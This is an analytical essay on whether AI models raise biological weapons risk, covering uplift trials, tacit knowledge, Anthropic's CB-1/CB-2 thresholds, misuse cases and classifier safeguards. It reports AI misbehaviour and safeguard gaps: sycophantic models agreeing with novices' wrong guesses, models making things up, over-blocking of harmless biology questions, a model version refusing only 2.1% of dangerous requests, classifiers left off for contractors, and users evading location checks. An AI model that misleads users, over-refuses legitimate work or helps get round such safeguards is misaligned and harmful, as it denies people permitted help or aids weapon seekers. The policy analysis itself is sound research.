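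The forecasts were wrong about the result, but this does not show that they were wrong about the true effect. The trial would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two-thirds of the time, so its result cannot refute a forecast of one. The result is stronger evidence against the specific forecast that 27% of the model group would succeed. If that had been the true rate, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to finish, and the chance of only four finishing would have been tiny.

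A tenfold rise in laboratory success would have raised respondents' estimates of the outbreak risk only about fourfold. They put the risk at 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of people with models completed the core tasks, and at 1.3% if 50% did. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately started with a lower median estimate, 0.18%, and reduced it to 0.10% when they learned the result.

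### Cost, timing and the limits of one trial

Righetti, who helped to run the trial, described its lessons in an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for the LAB-Bench benchmark but well above his estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. He thinks skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Much of the cost is fixed, so testing another model with participants who have already enrolled adds relatively little.

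Timing is harder to fix. A developer may release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By December, the models they had tested were well over a year old.

Righetti therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks companies apply to each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. He accepts that this works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the release is reversible, which excludes openly released models. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

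The trial covered a single threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that he could not otherwise do. A finding that novices gained little does not show how much experts would gain. Righetti would like to see trials of teams of experts working on new designs, but experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight.

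Even for novices, the trial may have understated what a determined person could achieve, because real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and learn how to get better answers. Other companies may also build tools that make a model more useful months after its release. But the trial may instead have overstated what novices could achieve, because Active Site supplied a laboratory, equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine into one project. Some of these tasks were also simpler than the real work. Neither group's completion rate is therefore an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus.

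A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would settle more than further analysis of the 2025 data. Active Site seems to have begun one, or something similar, because MATS's *Active Site*, a description of projects for trainee AI safety researchers, refers to the group's own data from 2026. No results appear to be public yet. After learning the first trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many of the first group's failures had begun with an unworkable plan.

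## Whether expertise is what holds attackers back

Better advice makes an attack more likely only if lack of expertise is part of what prevents one. The argument's second premise is that scarce expertise is a main barrier, but a would-be attacker needs at least four things: intent, knowledge of what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, and the materials and organisation the work requires, including equipment, supplies, time and colleagues. A language model supplies knowledge directly and affects the other three less, or only indirectly.

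### Why attacks are rare

Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the contaminated letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

The practitioners think biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, and cannot protect his own side without a vaccination campaign that would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Language models make those easier too, so Olvera thinks the models don't yet change which weapon a violent person would choose.

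This reasoning fits groups with a cause and supporters to protect. It fits less well for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who they are, since such a person may not mind that an epidemic is uncontrollable. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Amodei worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people like this, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if it were easy. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such people there are.

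Many people already have the expertise. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, and almost none of them attack anyone. Most experts therefore don't attack because they lack the intent. But this is little evidence of what holds back people who do have it. Righetti's central estimate was that 0.3 in every million laboratory biologists with PhDs would attempt an attack in a given year. At that rate, 100,000 capable biologists would make one attempt about every 33 years. Attacks would be very rare even if all of those biologists could succeed easily, so their rarity alone does not establish that the weapons are hard to make.

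Specialists also disagree about how many people are capable. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and between one and a half and three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 trained people. He assumed that 10% of them know how to do one crucial step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough. At the lower end, this gives

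400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 40 people,

and at the upper end 70. The two specialists' totals differ by a factor of more than 100. Montague's may be too low, because multiplying the shares treats them as unrelated, and people who know the crucial step probably tend to work in laboratories equipped for it.

Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. The data may also get worse. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, point out that in 2024 the US government stopped funding the University of Maryland's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state groups. They also complain that hypothetical AI scenarios are crowding out evidence about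 actual weapons.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests are worrying, but they do not establish that anyone planned an attack. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve would also have a reason to hide their location.

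### What past weapons programmes had to learn

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a facility in Kazakhstan had to produce. The facility received detailed protocols and samples, yet it took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took three more years of testing, and the final weapon differed from the original.

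She gives other examples in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades. She says that only these two countries succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited.

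Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks teams held much of this knowledge collectively. When a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills but lose what they could only do together. Management also matters, because it determines whether people who have solved a problem talk to those still working on it. Secret programmes are bad at this because they divide their staff into groups that know little about one another and promote people they can trust. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

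The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a rich group that failed. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that it had about $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that the people working on the weapon had no applicable expertise in biology. If Aum had real experts, its failure suggests that general expertise is not enough; otherwise, the failure is what we would expect if expertise is the main barrier.

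In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls access to knowledge the key barrier to biological weapons, which is close to the argument's second premise. She disagrees with the third premise, that language models supply the expertise, because she thinks no document or chatbot can pass on the kind of knowledge that matters.

Her strongest cases are state programmes, in which governments wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver. The lone attacker or very small group in Righetti's threat model is less ambitious, so the years a government spent building an arsenal are a poor estimate of how long such an attacker would need.

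But specialists may also underestimate the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a certain weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. By the end he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. Her questions may have shaped these answers, since an interviewer who asks for obstacles will probably hear about some, but the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial also underestimated the difficulty.

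### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a post by SecureBio scientists, uses a three-part classification of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words but often has not. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge exists in the coordinated work of a group.

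Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics that involves two kinds of tacit knowledge. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. Later, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists then needed about a year of practice to match the results. The choice of grease was weak tacit knowledge, and a model could have passed it on if anyone had written it down. The year of practice mostly went into developing bodily skill, although seeing that the result was possible also gave the British a reason to keep trying.

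Models do best with weak tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to the publication Transformer that people call some knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to keep so many scattered details in mind, whereas a model does not. This would help explain why models outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions. Brent and McKelvey go further and consider it a mistake to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that models can describe in words what makes such projects succeed. The case shows that a determined individual can do difficult practical work, but it comes from chemistry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that biological weapons are harder because living organisms are unpredictable.

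Communal knowledge is the hardest for a model to learn. As an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, much of what organisations know is not written down, so a model cannot learn it from text. Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, similarly argues that AI systems that might be used to detect secret weapons programmes are not useful for judging the tacit side of weapons work, because they use data that people can quantify or codify. She considers AI-assisted biological weapons a distant possibility.

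### How long laboratory skills take to learn

Jia and colleagues think sceptics overstate how much tacit knowledge holds attackers back because they treat it as a single barrier. They estimate how long different laboratory skills take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
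| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues' estimates suggest that a patient beginner could learn most of the basic skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. In a later passage, which Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, they estimate that people can learn many of the skills for producing viruses in days and become competent within a few weeks. They add that imperfect technique is often good enough. They do not claim that anyone with basic laboratory skills could make a weapon.

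Their estimate for manual techniques looks about right. Olvera's main example of a deceptively difficult skill is moving small amounts of liquid accurately, but most of the control group in the Active Site trial managed it without a teacher. Longer procedures are harder to learn that way, as the core tasks set by Hong and colleagues showed. Unlike a student, a secret attacker would also have to do without a teacher or hide his purpose from one.

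The months or years needed to adapt a procedure may hold attackers back most. In an interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it back home, perhaps because the water was different. A language model might have suggested checking the water, but only if he had known enough about the difference to describe it.

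SecureBio's timetable measures how long one person takes to learn a skill, so it does not address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisations, which concerns how people with different skills work together, often in secret. Jia and colleagues suggest that communal knowledge can in principle consist of expert judgement and bodily skill. If so, one person might acquire all of it, and a lone attacker has no colleagues to keep secrets from. But he would have to learn everything himself, including the skills that take years. SecureBio's reply is therefore most convincing for a patient individual attempting something simple, and much less convincing for a project that needs a team.

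The two sides also interpret history differently. In the passage Turner quotes, the SecureBio scientists say history shows that novices "are not bottlenecked by lab skills". If so, something else stopped most of them, and a model that taught only laboratory skills would not have removed that obstacle.

### When removing a barrier matters

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticised researchers for studying access to information separately from everything an attacker would have to do next. They reviewed four early studies of attack planning, including the RAND and OpenAI trials. Three of the studies compared models with the internet. None of those three found a statistically significant uplift, and the same contractor had taken part in all of them. Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate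 threat", but thought it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

The paper's review of the evidence relied on small trials and is now out of date, because Anthropic's 2025 planning trial found a much larger effect. Several of the paper's authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in avoiding strict rules. But the paper's main recommendation still holds: researchers should analyse the whole process from intention to release, and no published trial has tested more than a few steps of it.

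A simple model shows why the rest of the chain matters. For a person who already intends an attack, let k be the chance that he has the necessary knowledge, s the chance that he also has the skill, and m the chance that someone with both can get the materials and organisation. His chance of success is

k × s × m.

The number of people who attempt an attack represents intent. The figures below are invented, and we assume the language model supplies all the missing knowledge and nothing else.

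| | Knowledge | Skill | Materials and organisation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High barriers elsewhere, no model | 20% | 2% | 5% | 0.02% |
| High barriers elsewhere, with a model | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Low barriers elsewhere, no model | 20% | 90% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Low barriers elsewhere, with a model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The model makes success five times as likely in both cases, but it adds only 0.08 percentage points when the other barriers are high, compared with almost 65 when only knowledge was missing. Montague's estimate works the same way. If a model taught everyone in his starting group the crucial step, the number of capable people would rise tenfold, but only to between 400 and 700, because most of the group would still lack the equipment or the privacy.

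Real barriers are connected. A model may also help people learn skills faster, plan purchases and coordinate their work, as Olvera acknowledges. If, in the high-barrier case, it supplied the knowledge and also doubled the chances of getting the skill and the materials, success would be 20 times as likely, but the chance would still be only 0.4%. Secrecy lowers the chance of success, because someone who has to hide his work will find it harder to get training, equipment and colleagues than an ordinary scientist would. Figures based on ordinary scientists will therefore be too high.

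The barriers can also fall for other reasons. Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher, sees the move from digital design to physical work as a significant bottleneck, but thinks interactive training, standardisation and automation might make it easier. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to reduce the need for expertise eventually. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes an early example from Shanghai, AutoDNA, whose AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments with DNA. Users need less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, supplied it and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Turner notes that the published work doesn't show that novices could use it for anything dangerous. If systems like this become common and easy to use, advice that helps attackers little today could help them much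 more.

Governments can also raise barriers unrelated to AI. In the bottom row of the table, cutting access to materials from 90% to 9% would reduce the chance of success from 81% to 8.1%, lower than before the model was available. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk are of this sort. Yet in early 2026 no US law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

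### Advice that a novice cannot judge

People who need expert advice are usually poor judges of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would not notice, and that even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions. An expert could spot more errors but needs the help less. Transformer reported in early 2026 that in biology tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly through sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If a novice suggests the wrong explanation for a failure, the model may agree.

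Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, has suggested using this weakness as a safeguard by having models give plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions. The same answers could mislead legitimate researchers who ask similar questions, and they might not notice the errors either.

The problem is less serious when the model is usually right. A novice can follow an answer without judging it, and in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Asking again or consulting several models can also help. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If the models all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement will give the user false confidence.

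Experiments provide another check, because even a novice can see from a failed experiment that something is wrong. But the failure doesn't show him what to fix, and every attempt uses time and materials. Some failures also go unnoticed until the weapon is used. Aum's members, for example, believed their weapon worked when they released it.

Models are also making fewer mistakes, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. Suppose a model gives bad advice 20% of the time, and an expert catches 80% of its errors while a novice catches 10%. The expert is then misled 4% of the time and the novice 18%. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, these rates fall to 0.4% and 1.8%. The novice is still four and a half times as likely to be misled, but the gap has shrunk from 14 percentage points to 1.4. Better models can therefore remove most of this problem for questions that a user can describe fully. They will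 help less when a failure is caused by something the user has not noticed, like the water in the Belgian laboratory.

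## Who would be helped, and whether the advice reaches them

Most uplift trials have used novices, because novices far outnumber experts. Critics think that people with training will gain dangerous abilities first, so a trial of novices may reveal the danger too late. The dispute also matters for safeguards, because an expert may need only a few answers from a model and so be harder to stop than a novice who needs hundreds.

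### Novices, experts and people in between

The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if it were feasible. A population of 300 million would then contain 300 potential attackers on average, while 200,000 people with PhDs in biology would contain 0.2. Raising every novice's chance of success by 0.07 percentage points would add 0.21 successful attacks on average, slightly more than the 0.2 added by raising every expert's chance from zero to 100%.

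Experts may be more likely to attempt an attack. Righetti's model assumes that, without AI, laboratory biologists with PhDs are ten times as likely to do so as science graduates. The FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. But even with a factor of ten, there would still be 300 potential attackers in the general population and only two among the experts.

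The case for studying experts is that models could make them dangerous sooner than novices. Trained people know what to ask, notice bad answers and can already do much of the laboratory work. Suppose a project takes 100 units of ability, of which an expert has 80, a science graduate 50 and a novice 10, and each year's new models add 10 units for everyone. The expert reaches 100 after two years, the graduate after five and the novice after nine. A developer that waited for novices to succeed would get its first warning seven years after experts could complete the project.

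These arguments are compatible, since studying experts shows when the risk starts to grow and studying novices shows how large it could become. Some experts need no help with known weapons, though. The most informative group to study may be people with a degree in biology or a related subject who lack one or two particular skills. They far outnumber virologists, and they need to learn much less from a model than a novice would. The Active Site trial accepted only people with almost no laboratory experience, so it provides little evidence about this group.

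### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic has run planning trials with highly trained people. In 2025, it found that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In 2026, it tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a study with 33 participants. Those with the model earned 0.64 of the available marks and those without it 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but none of the plans was fully viable.

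The second result is a ratio of about 1.7, lower than the first, but the control groups may have differed, so the newer model did not necessarily help less. A gain of 27 percentage points among people with PhDs is large, and it counts against the idea that only beginners have much to learn from a model. OpenAI's 2024 trial also provided evidence against that idea, though less clearly.

A flawed plan is more worrying when an expert wrote it, because an expert with more time might correct the mistakes. But models can mislead experts too, especially outside their own field. In a small 2025 trial by Kevin Esvelt, biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those who had models did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because the models made things up, though the difference was not statistically significant.

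All of this was work on paper. By mid-2026 nobody had published a laboratory trial with experts, and none seems to have appeared since. This is a serious gap because the laboratory is where experts have their greatest advantage over the novices researchers have tested.

One reason for the gap is that experts differ so much. A researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with 20 years of virology are both experts, and in a small trial chance could easily put most of the professors in one group. A crossover trial avoids this by having each person work both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did for their written questions. If N people take part, individual scores have standard deviation σ, and a person's two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated effect is

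4σ²/N in an ordinary trial with two equal groups, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N in a crossover trial.

With a correlation of 0.7, the crossover trial needs only 15% as many participants for the same precision. Half of them should start with the model and half without it, in case people do better on their second task. Even then, what people learn from the model in the first task may help them in the second, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is.

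### What CB-1 and CB-2 require

Anthropic's two thresholds also roughly separate less capable users from more capable ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) defines both. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage but need not be new.

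A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

A model could halve the time a team of experts needs to develop a novel weapon and still not meet CB-2, because it would not replace any of them. Such a case is plausible. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

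The wording of CB-2 changed in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, identifies those attackers as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It also notes that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but the change looks like more than that. Anthropic now accepts that its models may significantly help such teams, which may well have met the old definition, but judges that the models fall short of the new one.

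The new definition has a rationale, because a model that replaces the scarcest experts removes a barrier that money alone may not overcome. But a developer needs some signal before a model can do that. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already acts as if such a level existed. It restricted access to dual-use biology more tightly on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models, although it judged both to be below CB-2.

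OpenAI's thresholds have a similar structure. Under the April 2025 version of its policy, a model is High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI compares the help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new model. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy sets its threshold by whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This criterion is closer to a measure of risk but harder to test.

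### Why Mythos 5.1 met only the first threshold

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model has them. It had already taken this precaution with weaker models. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

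The evidence on CB-2 is more mixed. In a molecular design task based on unpublished data, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. But Anthropic considers success at such tasks necessary but not sufficient for novel weapons work, and it based its decision mostly on what experts found when they worked with the model.

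The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no more than a simple search would provide) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist). Nobody gave it a 4, and the median among the biologists was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

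Anthropic identified four weaknesses that ruled out CB-2:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing, offered overoptimistic plans and missed how errors add up over a long programme.
- It occasionally misreported what published studies had found.
- It gave unhedged estimates and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

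The second and third weaknesses support the view that experts are the group to watch. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt a harmful design. The fellows produced plans that were only marginally feasible, and found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

Another exercise suggests that the model can help people with general training catch up with specialists. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one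 specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is some of the only evidence about people with general training, but it is weak evidence of uplift because there were only five teams and no control group, and planning a defence may differ from planning an attack.

Outside reviewers of the system card agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how much the finding depends on the judgement of a few people. Three chemistry experts are too few when one gives the lowest possible score and the other two give the second highest. The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders access to study the risks from autonomy. They thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model's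 ability in the molecular design task by giving it too little computing power.

Anthropic also concedes that its experts mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, and it suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. If so, the test made the final model look less dangerous than it is. None of this shows that the finding was wrong, but expert panels are slow to assemble, so a developer that releases a new model every few months will have trouble repeating the test properly each time. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, ten weeks later.

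### Five cases from Anthropic's misuse report

Trials cannot show who is seeking this help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved.

| Who was involved | Kind of concern | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
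| Researchers seeking a grant for work at a military institute | Making a virus spread more easily and escape immunity | Blocked the requests, banned the accounts, told the authorities and other AI companies |
| A researcher with a credible institutional background | Studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Blocked high-risk work on its stronger models, banned the account |
| A customer of a reseller, seeking a grant for a state-associated laboratory | Studying how certain viruses disable immune defences | Did not block the work, later banned the account |
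| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Cataloguing and redesigning natural toxins, with new medicines as the stated aim | Did not block the work, later banned the account |
| A researcher in a national research programme | Redesigning toxins and keeping progress reports deliberately vague | Left the work largely unblocked, later banned the accounts |

The cases are good evidence of demand. Working scientists, some with state support, wanted American models enough to use them from places where Anthropic does not offer its services. In the first case, the operators of the service the researchers used returned within days of the ban. They also sent another company's model requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

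The cases are much weaker evidence of intent. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. All of it concerned natural threats to public health, he said, and armed forces also study diseases to protect their troops. To find out, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence of a weapons programme.

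The cases also don't measure uplift, since nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. In the second case, Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, because the researcher could use only its weakest models. In the third, Claude Opus 5 helped to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. That probably saved the applicant a lot of time, but it didn't necessarily improve the experiment. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer.

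All five cases involved trained researchers, but Anthropic chose the most notable cases, not a representative sample, so they don't settle the dispute in favour of studying experts. A novice who openly asked for a weapon would probably be refused and would make a less interesting case study. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because Anthropic was looking for institutions, it could not have learned much about individuals working alone.

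These cases also involve different people from the argument for putting advice first, which is mainly about individuals and small groups who lack expertise. A state programme already has experts, and a model may help them work faster. That could be a serious danger, but a trial with novices would not detect the speedup.

### Which users the safeguards stop

Besides training models to refuse, developers run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) and monitor accounts. These measures probably work better against novices than against experts. Suppose each dangerous request has an independent 5% chance of leading the company to investigate. The chance of an investigation is then about 95% for a novice who needs 60 answers and about 10% for an expert who needs two. An expert's questions are also harder to distinguish from ordinary research.

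The September cases fit this pattern. Anthropic says it designed its classifier to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and that it intentionally let the two toxin projects proceed. It concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's purpose in highly technical work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why developers want more than one layer of safeguards. One of its tests consists of dangerous requests related to DNA order screening. With the classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models refused all of these requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this in late October 2026, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so ordinary users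 would not have seen the weakness.

The fault could still have mattered. If the classifiers missed one dangerous request in 100, a model that refused 2.1% of the requests that got through would answer about 98 of every 10,000 dangerous requests sent, compared with ten for a model that refused 90%. Developers may also switch off classifiers for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main barrier. It is encouraging that an outside tester found the fault and OpenAI corrected it before the release on November 17, but the episode also shows that a new model can lose a protection its predecessors had.

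In a larger failure, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no checks that could stop even a CB-1 attacker. The same fault kept the exchanges out of the company's review systems.

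Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

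That conclusion is plausible. At Righetti's rate for science graduates without AI, 50,000 people would produce about 0.0015 attempted attacks a year. The contractors may not have been typical graduates, but the rate would have to be hundreds of times higher for even one attempt to be likely. The review is weaker evidence, because staff could read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, and a careful expert's questions might not have looked dangerous.

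The episode is more worrying for what it implies about safeguards in general. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms, and the company now thinks that other, similar problems are more likely to exist. In a separate incident, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks without blocking classifiers. Tests of a public product cannot reveal such failures, because they occur in parts of a company that the tests do not cover.

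### The cost to legitimate science

Strict safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Some users found that these transfers interrupted their work even when their requests were harmless. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules and cut the transfers by about 85%, according to *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026). Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology now get through much more often, but the model still withholds help with dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

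Many false alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of these but also blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 500,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would let through about 425,000 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more dangerous requests would also get through, which the 85% figure does not show.

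Anthropic loosened the rules even though its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker significant uplift. Some risk had remained under the earlier rules, because Opus 5 answered in Fable's place, and Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, but they cover less of biology.

Researchers who need the restricted help can apply for it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it expanded the programme through which biomedical organisations can use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting lets a company consider who is asking, which a classifier cannot do reliably, but it favours large, established institutions in countries that the company serves. An expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder thought the September cases could have involved legitimate researchers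 seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues. If so, the restrictions also hinder scientists who study diseases common in their own countries.

No US law requires a developer to accept these costs. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary. A company that loses customers to a less careful competitor has a reason to relax its rules, and dangerous users can move to that competitor too.

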